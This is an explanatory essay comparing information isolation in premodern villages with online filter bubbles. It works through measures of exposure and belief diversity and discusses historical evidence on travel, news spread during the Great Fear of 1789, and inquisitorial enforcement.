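# Information isolation in premodern communities and in algorithmic filter bubbles

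## What is being compared, and how diversity is measured

Information isolation means that a person or group encounters only a narrow range of facts and opinions. For most of history, distance and illiteracy kept most news out of most places, and churches and rulers punished people who spread forbidden news. Since the early years of the web, scholars and politicians have worried that software also isolates people by showing each user what it predicts that user will like.

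Premodern communities and filter bubbles each have a stereotype. In the stereotypical premodern village (before about 1800), nobody travels far, hardly anyone reads and everyone believes the same things. This picture combines four claims: little information reached the village, what did arrive reached everyone alike, everyone accepted it, and people in the next valley believed something else. Any one of these could be false while the others were true. Villagers might hear plenty of news and still agree about God, or hear almost none and quarrel about him constantly. The same is true of later pre-broadcast communities, which radio and television had not yet reached.

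The filter bubble is the newer picture of information isolation. In *Cause for Concern*, an extract from his 2011 book *The Filter Bubble*, Eli Pariser describes website filters as prediction engines. They use what a person has done online and what similar people liked to predict what the person will want next, and then show it to them. Websites do this because pages that fit their users better sell more advertisements. Pariser grants that people have always picked media to suit themselves, but he argues that filter bubbles are new in three ways. First, each user is alone in a filter bubble, whereas the viewers of a golf channel share a frame of reference. Second, the filtering is invisible, because users cannot inspect the assumptions behind their results. Third, users do not choose to enter the bubble the way they choose to watch a partisan news channel.

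Pariser's book opens with an anecdote that the media scholar Axel Bruns quotes in *Filter bubble* (2019). During the Deepwater Horizon oil spill of 2010, Pariser asked two friends to search for "BP", the oil company at the centre of the disaster. One saw investment information and the other saw news. Both friends were educated, left-leaning women from the northeastern United States, so the anecdote illustrates a difference within one social group, whereas much of the later worry about filter bubbles concerns differences between groups, such as the left and the right. Bruns, who doubts the whole idea, complains that Pariser never clearly defined the term "filter bubble".

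A decade earlier, the legal scholar Cass Sunstein had raised a related worry about readers who do the filtering themselves. *Democracy and the Internet* (Sunstein, 2001) starts from the "Daily Me", Nicholas Negroponte's phrase for a package of news whose reader has chosen every component in advance. Sunstein argued that a society of varied people needs two things that such a package doesn't provide. The first is chance encounters. Someone who opens a city newspaper comes across a story on Germany or the minimum wage, reads it, and sometimes changes their mind. The second is common experience, which gives strangers something to talk about and helps them see one another as fellow citizens. Sunstein argued that the lead story on the evening news was a reference point for many millions of people when the United States had three television networks, but that fewer stories reach everybody as the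 options multiply.

Sunstein also proposed an explanation of how narrow exposure changes beliefs. Researchers in more than a dozen countries have found that when people who lean the same way discuss an issue, they tend to end up with more extreme views. They hear mostly arguments for the side they already favour, and they also shift towards the dominant view so that the others will think well of them. Sunstein did not regard this as always bad, since abolitionists and civil rights campaigners made one another's views more extreme in the same way. Michael Schudson, in *Shaking Hands*, a reply to Sunstein, accepts that free choice of media is a mixed blessing but thinks the concern is exaggerated. Common experience also comes from everyday life, and Schudson thinks that kind has not been shrinking and may even be growing.

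### Exposure, belief and trust

Exposure is the information and opinions a person encounters, whether or not the person accepts them. Belief homogeneity is the degree to which members of a group hold the same beliefs. Knowing one is not enough to infer the other. In *Ideological Segregation Online and Offline*, Gentzkow and Shapiro (2010) measured how far American conservatives and liberals get their news from the same places, but cautioned that their data do not show how people turn what they read into beliefs. Two people can read the same article and disagree more afterward. They may be stubborn, but the response can also be rational, since a reader with good reason to distrust a newspaper should give its reports less weight. People who read quite different things can also agree, for instance because they all learned the belief as children.

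Trust therefore matters a great deal, and the philosopher C. Thi Nguyen bases an influential distinction on it in *Echo Chambers and Epistemic Bubbles*. In an epistemic bubble, other views are missing because they do not reach people, which can happen without anyone intending it. People choose friends for company, then get their news from those friends, and friends tend to think alike. Social scientists use the term selective exposure for a person's own choice of agreeable sources and company. Outside forces can have the same effect, and Nguyen includes both state censorship and personalised ranking among them. Pariser's filter bubble is thus one kind of epistemic bubble, created by technology, and a neighbourhood where like-minded people have settled is another.

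Members of an echo chamber hear other views but distrust the people who hold them. Nguyen adapted the idea from Jamieson and Cappella's study of conservative American media, above all the talk-radio host Rush Limbaugh, whose attacks on the "mainstream media" gave listeners a reason to discount rival accounts in advance. Under Nguyen's full definition, members trust insiders far more than outsiders, and the group creates that gap by attributing some fault, such as dishonesty, to outsiders and inflating the standing of its own people. Members must also accept a set of core beliefs, some of which justify the gap.

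Often a leader has also told followers to expect outsiders to deny the truth, so every denial confirms the leader's prediction. Nguyen's real-world example is Pizzagate, a conspiracy theory about a child sex trafficking ring in a pizza restaurant. Edgar Welch, a member of the online forum where the theory had grown, forced his way into the restaurant with a rifle, found no captive children and surrendered. Other forum members concluded that he was a paid actor.

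Nguyen argues that exposure alone can burst an epistemic bubble, but that it does nothing to an echo chamber or makes it worse. Counts of what people encounter can therefore refute a claim that they live in epistemic bubbles, but not a claim that they live in echo chambers. Nguyen faults researchers who found liberals and conservatives visiting the same news sites and concluded that echo chambers do not exist. Similarly, a hamlet that no stranger visits is an epistemic bubble, while a busy market town may be an echo chamber if its preachers have taught residents to expect lies from heretics. Nguyen adds that the distinction is conceptual and that a real community can practise both forms of exclusion. Others in the field use the terms more loosely. *Modeling the Movement of Beliefs* (2025), which summarises Nguyen's contrast as one between exposure and trust, notes that systematic reviews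 have found the two terms used in so many senses that results are sometimes impossible to compare.

### Four quantities that move separately

"Diversity" covers at least four things, and arguments about isolation go wrong when they confuse one with another. Breadth is how many different sources or topics one person encounters, and how evenly. Sameness within a group is how alike its members are in what they encounter or believe. Difference between groups is how much one group as a whole differs from another. The shared core is the information that many members of a population encounter.

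Breadth, the common core and the difference between camps can change separately, as an invented country shows. At first it has three television channels, and everybody watches all three. Breadth is small, the core includes every channel, and left and right see the same things. If the country instead has a thousand channels and each person picks ten at random, breadth more than triples. The core almost disappears, since two people have on average a tenth of one channel in common, and Sunstein's fear about common experience comes true. Left and right still do not differ, because the picking was random. The fear of warring camps comes true only if left-wing viewers all settle on one set of ten channels and right-wing viewers on another ten. Breadth then stays at ten and each camp regains a core of its own, but the difference between the camps is as large as it can be.

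The stereotypical village has little breadth, great sameness among its people and a large core that covers everyone in it. Pariser's bubble also has little breadth, but it has no sameness and no core if we take literally the statement that each user is alone inside it. The two are alike in only one of the four respects. A partisan camp online is more like the village, and much of what people now say about filter bubbles describes such camps.

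### The effective number

Breadth is the easiest of the four to put into figures. A plain count of sources misleads, because someone who takes 99% of the news from one website and glances at a second has not doubled anything. Ecologists met the same difficulty when they counted species, and solved it with an effective number: the number of equally used sources that would give the same diversity as the actual, uneven mix. In its most common form it is

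effective number = 1 / Σp²

where each p is the share of a person's attention that goes to one source, and Σ means that one squares the shares and adds them up. The sum Σp² has a simple meaning of its own. It is the chance that two items, drawn at random from everything the person reads, come from the same source.

A hypothetical person who gives 0.9 of their attention to one source and 0.1 to another has Σp² = 0.81 + 0.01 = 0.82. Their effective number of sources is 1/0.82 = 1.22, only slightly more than the 1 for someone with a single source. Shares of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 give Σp² = 0.25 + 0.09 + 0.04 = 0.38, and an effective number of 1/0.38 = 2.63. Three equal shares would give exactly 3.

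The formula treats every source as wholly unlike every other, so it can overstate diversity when sources repeat one another. Nguyen borrows Wittgenstein's image of a man who looks through a stack of identical newspapers and grows surer of the headline with each copy. The formula gives a reader of five such papers an effective number of 5, though together they contain only one paper's information. People also copy one another's opinions in person. Sunstein describes a chain of neighbours in which Mary fears a waste dump, Joan is unsure and follows Mary, Carl follows them both, and Don then faces what look like three independent opinions. Similarly, a villager who talks with thirty acquaintances may hear the same rumour from all of them.

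### The isolation index

For the difference between two groups in what they encounter, Gentzkow and Shapiro borrowed the isolation index from research on racial segregation. It captures how much more one group meets its own side than the other group does. They begin with outlets, which may be websites or newspapers but also neighbourhoods or workplaces, and compute for each one the share of its visits that come from conservatives. People who call themselves neither conservative nor liberal drop out. A person's conservative exposure is the average of that share over the outlets the person visits. The index is then the average conservative exposure of conservatives minus the average conservative exposure of liberals:

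S = Σ (C_j / C) × s_j − Σ (L_j / L) × s_j

C_j and L_j are the conservative and liberal visits to outlet j, and C and L are the totals over all outlets. The conservative share of outlet j's visits is s_j = C_j / (C_j + L_j). S is 0 if conservatives and liberals divide their visits among the outlets in the same proportions, and 1 if no outlet has visitors from both groups.

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that 100 conservatives and 100 liberals each visit one of two sites. Sixty of the conservatives and forty of the liberals choose site A, and the rest choose site B. A's audience is then 60% conservative and B's is 40%. The conservatives' average exposure is 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.52, and the liberals' is 0.4 × 0.6 + 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.48. The index is the difference, 0.04. Gentzkow and Shapiro show that the same figure can be calculated by supposing that each visitor meets a random other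 visitor to the same site. Here 48% of meetings would be between a conservative and a liberal, compared with 50% if everyone used a single site, which gives 1 − 0.48/0.50 = 0.04.

Measurements of small groups need a correction, because counting people as part of their own surroundings makes them look more surrounded by similar people than they are. Gentzkow and Shapiro therefore exclude each person from the audience they treat that person as exposed to.

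A more serious limit is that the index depends on who else is in the audience and not on what the outlet prints. Gentzkow and Shapiro connect the two through their earlier finding that American daily newspapers with more conservative readers have a more conservative slant, and they assume that other media behave the same way. This assumption fails badly for a village with one pulpit. Believers and doubters hear the same sermon, so the index is zero, the score for perfect mixing, even though nobody has heard a second opinion. An effective number of 1 would have shown that the village had only one source.

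### Cultural F_ST

The corresponding figure for beliefs comes from genetics, where F_ST measures how far populations differ in their genes. Cultural F_ST is the share of all variation in beliefs or customs that lies between groups and not within them. For a belief that each person either holds or does not hold,

F_ST = (variance of the group shares) / p(1 − p)

A group share is the fraction of one group that holds the belief, p is the fraction of everyone who holds it, and p(1 − p) is the total variance of a yes-or-no trait. *Human large-scale cooperation as a product of competition between cultural groups* (Handley and Mathew, 2020) applies the formula to herding peoples in Kenya and weights each group by the number of people sampled. When groups are the same size, the variance of the group shares is their average squared distance from p.

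If 90% of one village and 10% of another the same size hold a belief, p is 0.5 and each village lies 0.4 away from it. The variance is 0.16, the total is 0.25, and F_ST is 0.64. If the shares in two online camps of equal size are 60% and 40%, each camp lies 0.1 away from p, the variance is 0.01, and F_ST is 0.04. In this invented example, the villages differ from each other far more than the camps do.

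In *Migration, acculturation, and the maintenance of between-group cultural variation*, Mesoudi (2018) explains that the statistic compares the chance that two people from the same group share a trait with the chance that two people from the whole population do. The table shows this comparison for the villages and the camps, and for two more invented pairs of villages.

| Invented case | Overall share (p) | Chance that two people from one group agree | Chance that any two people agree | F_ST |
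|---|---|---|---|---|
| Villages at 90% and 10% | 0.50 | 0.82 | 0.50 | 0.64 |
| Online camps at 60% and 40% | 0.50 | 0.52 | 0.50 | 0.04 |
| Villages at 8% and 0% | 0.04 | 0.93 | 0.92 | 0.04 |
| Villages at 100% and 100% | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | none |

The camps and the villages at 8% and 0% have the same F_ST but are very different. The camps are evenly split overall, while in the villages a few dissenters live among people who otherwise all agree. F_ST is a ratio and does not measure total variation, which is given by p(1 − p) and is 0.25 for the camps and about 0.04 for the villages. Beheim and Bell (2024), in *Why cultural distance can promote – or impede – group-beneficial outcomes*, illustrate this with simulated sets of nine groups that have equal F_ST, although the trait is rare in one set and common in the other. They add that the mathematics provides no basis for calling a given value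 large or small, or for comparing values for different traits. An F_ST of 0.64 is sixteen times 0.04, but that does not mean the villagers are sixteen times as isolated.

The last row of the table shows a case that F_ST cannot measure. If everybody everywhere holds the belief, the total variance is zero, so F_ST is zero divided by zero, which is undefined. This complete agreement across a whole countryside is the strongest form of the old picture of the unanimous village. It shows up only in the agreement within each group, so belief homogeneity needs a separate measure.

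A 60/40 split produced 0.04 under both the isolation index and F_ST because the two measures use the same arithmetic. Gentzkow and Shapiro prove that their index equals the variance in ideology between outlets divided by the total variance, which is F_ST with audiences in place of villages. The measures still describe different things, since the isolation index describes which audiences people belong to and F_ST describes what people believe.

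### Old records and platform logs

Platform logs record exposure, such as which page a device fetched and when, but not what the reader made of it. Old records were written for a purpose, often by a clerk or a clergyman, and they tend to cover what people professed or did and seldom what they had heard. Anyone who compares the uniform creed of a village with the varied browsing history of an internet user is therefore comparing belief with exposure, and would find a contrast even if the villager and the user were alike in both.

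Old records also leave out the variation within a group. Mesoudi observes that anthropologists often report differences between groups but seldom measure variation within them, which makes cultural F_ST hard to estimate even for societies that scholars have visited. If a traveller passes through two villages where 60% and 40% of people hold a belief, and writes that the first village believes it and the second does not, the F_ST calculated from those notes will be 1, when the true value is 0.04. Sources that describe a people by its typical custom therefore make the past look more uniform within communities, and more divided between them, than it was.

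Logs have gaps of a different sort. Gentzkow and Shapiro listed 1,379 political news and opinion sites, but their data supplier knew the audience's politics for only 119 of them, the larger ones. Their index counts visits, so frequent readers count for more than occasional ones. It also treats each site as a whole, although conservatives and liberals may read different pages of the same newspaper. They define a visit as viewing a site at least once in a day, and explain that a shorter window would probably increase measured segregation and a longer one reduce it, since the people most likely to visit a site also tend to stay longest. Historical evidence has no such fixed window, so a pedlar who came once a year counts for a good deal over a villager's lifetime but for nothing in a typical day.

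Comparisons between two modern settings have the same problem. Gentzkow and Shapiro had no logs of face-to-face contact, so they used a 2006 survey that asked Americans how many of their relatives, neighbours and workmates they were "pretty certain" were strongly liberal or strongly conservative. They applied the same formula to machine records and to people's impressions of their acquaintances, and the impressions left out moderates. Schudson's point about everyday life also applies here, because counts of books miss the harvests and floods that were part of a village's shared core, just as browsing histories miss school runs and heatwaves.

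Villages and online camps also differ in how people come to belong to them. Most villagers belong because they live there. If a researcher sorts internet users into liberals and conservatives and then finds that the two groups disagree about taxes, the disagreement is partly a result of the sorting. Nguyen illustrates the problem with a dieter who gathers a circle of trusted friends because they favour the same diet, and is then impressed that they all favour it. F_ST values for villages and camps are comparable only if the belief being measured played no part in drawing the boundaries.

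Better designs exist for the present. *The relationship between offline partisan geographical segregation and online partisan segregation* (2025) links data from the voter files of 180 million Americans to Twitter accounts, which makes it possible to measure the same person's isolation among neighbours and among online contacts. Nobody can do this for 1700. The nearest substitute is to question people who live in small communities now, as Handley and Mathew did with 759 herders from four ethnic groups in northern Kenya. They asked each person to accept or reject 49 statements about right conduct, chosen from a first list of 170. They phrased some statements negatively so that they would not mistake a habit of saying yes for agreement, and they interviewed only one member of each household. The answers give a count of dissenters inside each group, which the chronicles do not provide. But the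 interviews date from 2015 and 2016, and using them as evidence about a European parish three centuries earlier requires a separate argument that the two places worked alike.

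## How far people and news travelled before broadcasting

Part of the village stereotype is that little information ever arrived. Nobody recorded what villagers heard, so historians mostly infer it from how far people travelled. This is a reasonable substitute because nearly all news moved at the speed of a person, a horse or a ship until the electric telegraph spread in the nineteenth century.

### How news reached a village

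The market was the most regular channel for news. In English court records from 1500 to 1700, the average journey to market is 7.4 miles, short enough to walk there and back in a day. People went to trade and brought home what they heard. In 1626 Stephen Morvell, a travelling trader from Colne in Lancashire, lost a purse holding three unusual foreign coins at Preston fair, 27 miles from home. He later heard that such coins were changing hands in Ribchester, ten miles from Preston, and began to suspect a Ribchester woman who had sold him linen at the fair.

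People who moved for work also carried news. English servants usually lived with their employers and often changed households after a year, so a young woman who had worked in three parishes knew people in all of them.

Pedlars and soldiers came from further away, but less often. *Everyday Travel in Early Modern England* (Mansell, 2024) describes Thomas Hanwood, a pedlar born in Norfolk whom officials questioned in 1609 in Somerset, on the other side of the country. A pedlar could bring news from a dozen counties, though perhaps only once or twice a year. Soldiers on their way home had seen more of the world than anyone else in the village, but they tended to arrive in bursts after a war, and villagers had no way to check their stories.

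Sermons reached nearly everyone every week, free of charge, and English clergy also read out royal proclamations in church. No other channel reached so much of a parish, but everyone heard the same preacher, and church and crown could punish preachers who departed from the approved message.

Letters and print cost money and required someone who could read, but a literate neighbour could read a letter or pamphlet aloud to a whole room in the alehouse. The listeners then depended on the reader's choice of what to read. Literacy was lower among women than men, and among labourers than gentry, so women and the poor were more likely to rely on others to read to them.

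Travel was slow, and travelling faster was expensive. *Sorry, you'll have to walk!* (Rosevear, 2024) analyses 300,000 miles of journeys in diaries kept in England and Wales between the mid-1600s and the early 1800s. The table gives Rosevear's speeds and prices, in old pence (d).

| Way of travelling | Typical speed | Cost per mile | Who used it |
|---|---|---|---|
| On foot | 3 mph | nothing | everyone |
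| Carrier's wagon | 2 mph | about half a penny | poorer travellers |
| Own or borrowed horse | 5 mph | the horse's keep, or a small payment to its owner | the better-off, and people who could borrow from them |
| Hired horses, changed at each inn | nearly 10 mph | 6d | people in a hurry who could pay |
| Postchaise (a small hired carriage), by the 1770s | 8 mph | 9d to 18d, shared by up to four | the better-off |
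| Stagecoach, about 1800 | 8 mph | 3d to 4d inside, about half that outside | gentry and professionals inside, tradesmen, soldiers and servants outside |

An English labourer in the eighteenth century earned roughly a shilling a day. At that wage, travelling fifty miles on hired horses cost about 25 days' pay. The same journey by carrier's wagon cost two days' pay and took 25 hours on the road.

The diarists seldom walked more than 10 miles at a stretch and rarely travelled more than 50 miles in a day by any form of transport. To do business and be home by night, they had to stay within 10 to 15 miles, which Rosevear takes as the radius of regular experience. Diarists could write and had time to do so, so the radius was probably smaller for most of their neighbours.

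Even a radius of 10 miles took in about sixty English parishes, since England had roughly 10,000 parishes in about 50,000 square miles, or one for every five square miles. A villager who travelled that far could meet people from dozens of other villages without sleeping away from home, though many of those people would have heard their news in the same market town.

### Marriage distance

The best-known figures on how confined people were come from marriages. *Quantitative analysis of population-scale family trees with millions of relatives* (Kaplanis, Gordon and colleagues, 2018) uses 86 million public profiles that the researchers downloaded from Geni.com, a website where amateur genealogists build family trees and merge them when they find the same ancestor. After the researchers removed impossible relationships, such as a person who was both parent and child of someone else, the largest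 connected tree held 13 million people. They could place about 16 million profiles on a map, and used these locations to measure the distance between spouses' birthplaces.

Before 1750, most spouses had been born only about 10 km (6 miles) apart. The distance was 8 km for couples born around 1800, 19 km for those born around 1850, and about 100 km for those born in 1950. Columbia University's press release, *Crowdsourced Family Tree Yields New Insights about Humanity*, gives 19 km as the average for 1800 to 1850, but in the paper it is the distance at the end of that period.

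These figures cover only the families that hobbyists chose to trace. A small group of users made most of the profiles, and 85% of them come from Europe and North America. Kaplanis and colleagues worried that richer families might dominate, so they compared about 1,000 profiles with the records of everyone who died in Vermont between 1985 and 2010. Education, state of birth and cause of death matched almost perfectly. This supports the data for modern Vermont, but it doesn't show whether a family tree from 1700 over-represents farmers with land, who appear in more documents than labourers do. Genealogists also lose track of people who moved far away and left no record of where they came from, which would make the old distances look shorter than they were.

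Marriage distance is also an imperfect measure of how far news travelled. It records the distance between spouses' birthplaces, but a couple born in neighbouring villages may have met while both were servants in a distant town. People also heard news from many people they would never marry, including pedlars, preachers and customers. A short marriage distance is therefore good evidence that close personal ties were local, but weaker evidence that news was local.

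The study's results show that people went on marrying relatives for at least a generation after they could choose spouses from a wider area. Between 1650 and 1850, the average couple were about fourth cousins. Among people born between 1800 and 1850, couples' birthplaces grew further apart, yet couples became more closely related, the opposite of what we would expect if distance were what kept people marrying relatives. Marriage between relatives declined only among those born after 1850, some fifty years after distances had started to rise. Kaplanis and colleagues infer that changing customs did more than railways to end the practice.

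### The evidence for movement

Historians who read court records have found a much more mobile countryside. Witnesses explained where they had been and why, so their statements describe ordinary journeys that no one would otherwise have written down. Hailwood (2024), in *Everyday Life in a 17th Century English Village Episode 3*, uses such statements to ask whether villages were really cut off, and finds that people often travelled quite far for work and that surprisingly many moved in and out of villages, some of them from overseas.

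According to Mansell (2024), around two-thirds of people in England between about 1530 and 1650 moved home at least once, and about half of those who moved went further than 9 miles. So only about a third of the population ever moved further than 9 miles, and most people spent their lives within a day's walk of where they started. The figures therefore fit the family trees better than they first appear to.

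People also travelled for everyday work. John Smyth, a weaver, spent a week in May 1622 working in another man's house in Wiltshire, then set out on Sunday night and reached home, fourteen miles away, just before sunrise on Monday. Amy Clement took her father's peas and turnips about six miles to the markets in and around Bristol, summer and winter. The servants of Joanna King, a Somerset miller, rode the same distance to Bristol five times a week to fetch wheat. Clement and the servants were in regular contact with one of the largest ports in England without migrating, and could pass on what they heard there to anyone they talked to at home.

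Court witnesses could lie about their movements, and journeys were more likely to be recorded if something went wrong. The courts also heard from some groups far more than others. Mansell found only around 500 female servants among about 30,000 church court witnesses, although service was one of the main reasons young women moved. The records are strong evidence that travel was ordinary, but much weaker evidence of how often a typical person travelled.

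Villages already had outside ties in the early Middle Ages. *Neighbours and strangers*, a study of rural western Europe between 700 and 1000, says that very few rural groups lived in an "isolated bubble". In ninth-century Brittany, villagers had a clear sense of belonging to their own settlement. They met regularly and settled disputes in village courts, where they served as witnesses, sureties and judges. Yet agents of landlords and rulers regularly visited with demands, and the local priest passed on the teaching of a much larger literate church. Some priests compiled their own explanatory texts, adapting ideas from the Carolingian royal court for local use.

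A Breton villager of that time therefore heard about the outside world largely from people with authority over the village. The surviving evidence exaggerates this to some extent, since landowners and monasteries produced most of the documents and had little reason to record what a peasant heard from a cousin in the next valley. Still, the contrast with Amy Clement is probably real, because she could ask a dozen strangers in Bristol, none of them her lord, about the price of peas.

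### The Great Fear of 1789

In July 1789, days after a Paris crowd stormed the Bastille, a false rumour spread through the French countryside that armed brigands were coming. In many versions, aristocrats had sent them to destroy the harvest, starve the peasants and crush the Revolution. Towns and villages formed militias, and when no brigands came, many militiamen turned on the landowners. This panic, known as the Great Fear, lasted from 20 July to 6 August. On 4 August the National Assembly announced the end of feudal privileges.

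The Great Fear is the best available test of how fast news could move through a premodern countryside, because so many people wrote down when it reached them. The historian Georges Lefebvre collected the archival records almost a century ago and noted the date and place of each event. In *Epidemiology models explain rumour spreading during France's Great Fear of 1789*, Zapperi, Varlet-Bertrand and colleagues (2025) combined these records with maps of the eighteenth-century road network to reconstruct the rumour's most probable path from town to town. If panic reached one town on 24 July and another, 40 km along the same road, on 25 July, the first is a plausible source for the second. They then added data on each town, including its population, literacy, income, wheat prices and land ownership laws.

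They treated the rumour as an infection. In the standard model, which Kermack and McKendrick published in 1927, every member of a population is susceptible, infected or recovered. If S and I are the shares that are susceptible and infected, then

new infections per day = β × S × I

recoveries per day = γ × I

where β measures how easily the infection passes on and γ how quickly the infected recover. The ratio β/γ is the basic reproduction number, the average number of new cases that one case causes while almost everyone is still susceptible. Parent and Bastidon (2025), in *Epidémiologie de la Grande Peur*, an essay by two of the study's co-authors, explain that the team used a variant with four states, which allows for reinfection. A town that had calmed down could take fright again.

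The reproduction number was 1.5, according to the science news site Techno-Science. Since the network links towns, this means that each panicking town set off a panic in 1.5 others on average. Measles has a reproduction number of 12 or more. In the standard model, an epidemic with a number of 1.5 starts to shrink once a third of the population has caught it, and ends after reaching about 58%. Those figures assume that any town can infect any other, which was not true of France, but they show how a rumour can reach most of a country without being very contagious.

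The rumour travelled about 45 km a day on average and peaked on 30 July, according to the Università Statale di Milano press release *Rivoluzione Francese*. That is 28 miles a day, more than Rosevear's diarists would normally walk but well short of the 50 miles they could ride. It is about the pace one would expect if frightened people ran or rode to the next town, raised the alarm and left others to carry it further. At that speed, a single chain of messengers could cover 765 km in the 17 days of the panic. The rumour also advanced in several separate waves, so it could cross most of France without any one chain going the whole way.

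About 40% of the places the rumour reached were near a postal relay, a station where couriers changed horses. This suggests that the postal roads helped to spread it, but the figure means little without the share of all French towns that were near a relay. Relays also made it easier for soldiers, police and tax officials to reach a district, which may have given people nearby more reason to rebel, whatever they had heard. Even along the post roads, the rumour must often have spread by word of mouth. Interviewed for Popular Science's *Rumors spread like viruses. The French Revolution proved it*, Stefano Zapperi stressed that rumours that lead to riots still depend heavily on face-to-face contact.

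#### Panic or reason

The study's most contested finding is that the rumour spread most in populous towns where more people could read, incomes were higher and land ownership was more unequal. It mainly followed the valleys. As Parent and Bastidon describe the dispute, the social theorist Jon Elster sees the Great Fear as an outburst of emotion among illiterate peasants who were ready to believe anything, above all in remote places, while Lefebvre saw it as a reasoned revolt against an unequal order. Parent and Bastidon side firmly with Lefebvre, since the pattern they found is the opposite of what Elster's account predicts.

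Their best evidence comes from land law. In a broad arc from the south-west through the south-east to the north-east, a lord had to produce written title to his rights over the land. Peasants there could free themselves of the dues by burning the documents, and attacks on châteaux and records were most common in these areas. In the centre and west, the peasant had to prove ownership, so burning the lord's papers achieved nothing and peasants demanded a written renunciation instead. In Brittany, the lord's rights were inseparable from the land, so peasants had no reason to destroy anything. Peasants evidently knew the law of their district and acted on it. They also used little violence, and fewer than 20 people are believed to have died.

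This is convincing about what people did once they had mobilised, but less so about why they believed in the brigands. People could panic over an imaginary army and, within days, choose deliberately which papers to burn. The link with literacy is also a comparison between towns, so it does not show that the people who could read spread the rumour. People in literate towns on good roads also wrote more letters, so their panics were more likely to enter the archives that Lefebvre searched. A village where nobody could write may have been just as frightened and left no record.

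The argument from timing is weaker still. Parent and Bastidon point out that the fear faded on 6 August, two days after the Assembly abolished feudal privileges, and conclude that the movement stopped because it had achieved its aim. But the panic had peaked on 30 July, five days before the vote. At 45 km a day, news of the vote would have travelled only 90 km from Versailles by 6 August, while the rumour was dying out hundreds of kilometres away in the Pyrenees and Brittany. Fast couriers could have gone further, but hardly far enough to calm mountain villages in two days. The rumour may have stopped because it had nowhere left to spread, and Parent and Bastidon suggest in a footnote that the mountains and the sea acted as barriers.

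#### Why villagers could not check

The villagers had very little information to judge the rumour by. World History Encyclopedia's *Great Fear* notes that Lefebvre counted a breakdown in communication with Paris among the causes of the Great Fear, along with food shortages, unemployment and fear that the nobles and foreign powers would retaliate. Villagers could send someone to the next town to check the rumour, but that town had often heard the same story from the same direction a few hours earlier, so its agreement added no evidence, as in Sunstein's chain of neighbours.

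A denial would not have helped much either. The nobles were best placed to know whether they were hiring brigands, but the rumour itself was a reason to distrust them. In Nguyen's terms, the lack of reliable news from Paris was an epistemic bubble, while the distrust of the nobility somewhat resembled an echo chamber. The only test available to everybody was to wait and see whether the brigands came. This refuted the report of an attack within a day or two, but the suspicion of an aristocratic plot remained.

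### How many independent sources a villager had

No one has measured how many independent sources a villager could draw on, but we can reason about it using the effective number. Suppose, using invented shares, that a seventeenth-century villager got 50% of all outside news from the market, 20% from the pulpit, 15% from servants and migrants, 10% from pedlars, and 5% from letters and print read aloud. Then Σp² = 0.325 and the effective number is 3.1. If the servants, migrants and pedlars mostly repeated what they had heard in the same market town, their shares should be added to the market's. The villager then has three sources, with shares of 75%, 20% and 5%, and the effective number falls to 1.7.

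A fair guess is therefore that villagers had two or three independent sources for regional news. They had many more for the price of wheat or a neighbour's conduct, because they could go and look. News of a distant battle or a plot at court often came from a single source, however many people repeated it.

Men's and women's travel differed less than the stereotype of the housebound wife suggests. Among recorded English journeys between 1500 and 1700 that crossed a parish boundary to reach a market or carry goods or messages, about 13% of men's and 4% of women's went further than 20 miles, although the sample includes only 74 journeys by women. Kaplanis and colleagues found that over the past 300 years women in Europe and North America moved more often than men but over shorter distances. The median distance between a mother's birthplace and her child's was 1.6 times the distance for fathers,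 but fathers were more likely to have been born in another country. A wife who had married into a village therefore often had a second source of news in the parish where she grew up, while news from far away was more likely to come from a man.

Wealth affected how much outside news people could get. A gentleman could read, receive letters and hire horses, so he could compare an account from London with the local one, while a labourer could compare only what people within walking distance had said. Some of the poorest people, such as pedlars and vagrants, travelled further than most farmers, but officials tried to stop them, and respectable villagers may not have believed them.

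Region could matter as much as wealth. A family in the hills might wait weeks for news that a family six miles from Bristol had already heard from the port. The Great Fear also spread unevenly. Parent and Bastidon cite a local study of the Soissonnais, north-east of Paris, which found that the panic mainly affected the grain-growing plains with their large estates and passed over the poorer hills around them.

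How far people and news travelled changed slowly until the late eighteenth century. English coach travel outside the towns grew steadily after 1760, as turnpike trusts used tolls to repair the main roads. By 1830 a mail coach that left London in the evening could travel 240 miles by the following evening, more than eight times as far as the Great Fear had travelled in a day. But the coach kept to the main road, and a village ten miles from it still got news only when someone went there.

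## How authorities punished dissent, and what people believed anyway

Slow travel limited what villagers heard, and fear of punishment kept them from repeating some of it. In Catholic Europe, church and crown punished people who spoke against the faith. Most people learned by listening, so when villagers kept quiet to stay safe, their neighbours heard less.

Historians still argue about whether this silence meant agreement. Most of their evidence comes from inquisitions, the tribunals that tried baptised Christians for heresy, or holding to beliefs the Church had condemned.

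### How enforcement worked

Enforcement started with compulsory worship. From 1215 the Church required every adult to confess to the parish priest at least once a year and to take communion at Easter. Priests could ask about doubts during confession, and neighbours could watch for signs of them at mass. *Beyond Religion* (Weltecke, 2008) cites a man in fourteenth-century Bohemia who was reported to the inquisition because he would not look at the Eucharist, the consecrated bread, during mass.

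Weltecke also finds that ordinary parish discipline was often weak. Priests had little training and came from the same community as their parishioners, and religious writers complained about people who stayed away on Sundays or disrupted the sermon with laughter. Such lapses were usually sins, which a priest could forgive, rather than crimes. Heresy and blasphemy were crimes, and both were normally discovered because somebody had heard them.

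The courts depended on denunciation. In Spain, where the Inquisition operated from 1478 to 1834, a trial began with a secret report. A prosecutor and then the tribunal reviewed the report, and the main evidence almost always came from the suspect's relatives and acquaintances (Drelichman, Vidal-Robert and Voth, 2021, *The Long Run Effects of Religious Persecution*). More than a quarter of the trials concerned "heretical propositions", a charge that covered spoken remarks as well as theological writings, so people could not be sure who might report what they said.

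Le Roy Ladurie (1978), in *Montaillou*, describes how suspects were treated in the diocese of Pamiers, in southern France, where Bishop Jacques Fournier ran an unusually thorough inquisition from 1318 to 1325. The parish priest delivered the summons, and the bayle, the local lord's officer, arrested suspects who did not come. Suspects swore an oath on the Gospels and answered Fournier's questions, often at great length. He compared their answers with those of other prisoners and asked for more details when the stories differed. Between sessions he could let suspects go home or lock them up. Those in the strictest confinement were kept in fetters in a small cell and lived on black bread and water. He used torture in only one case. The court held 578 interrogations in 98 cases, including 160 interrogations of witnesses. Even listening to a heretic was risky, because the listener might have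 to describe the conversation under oath.

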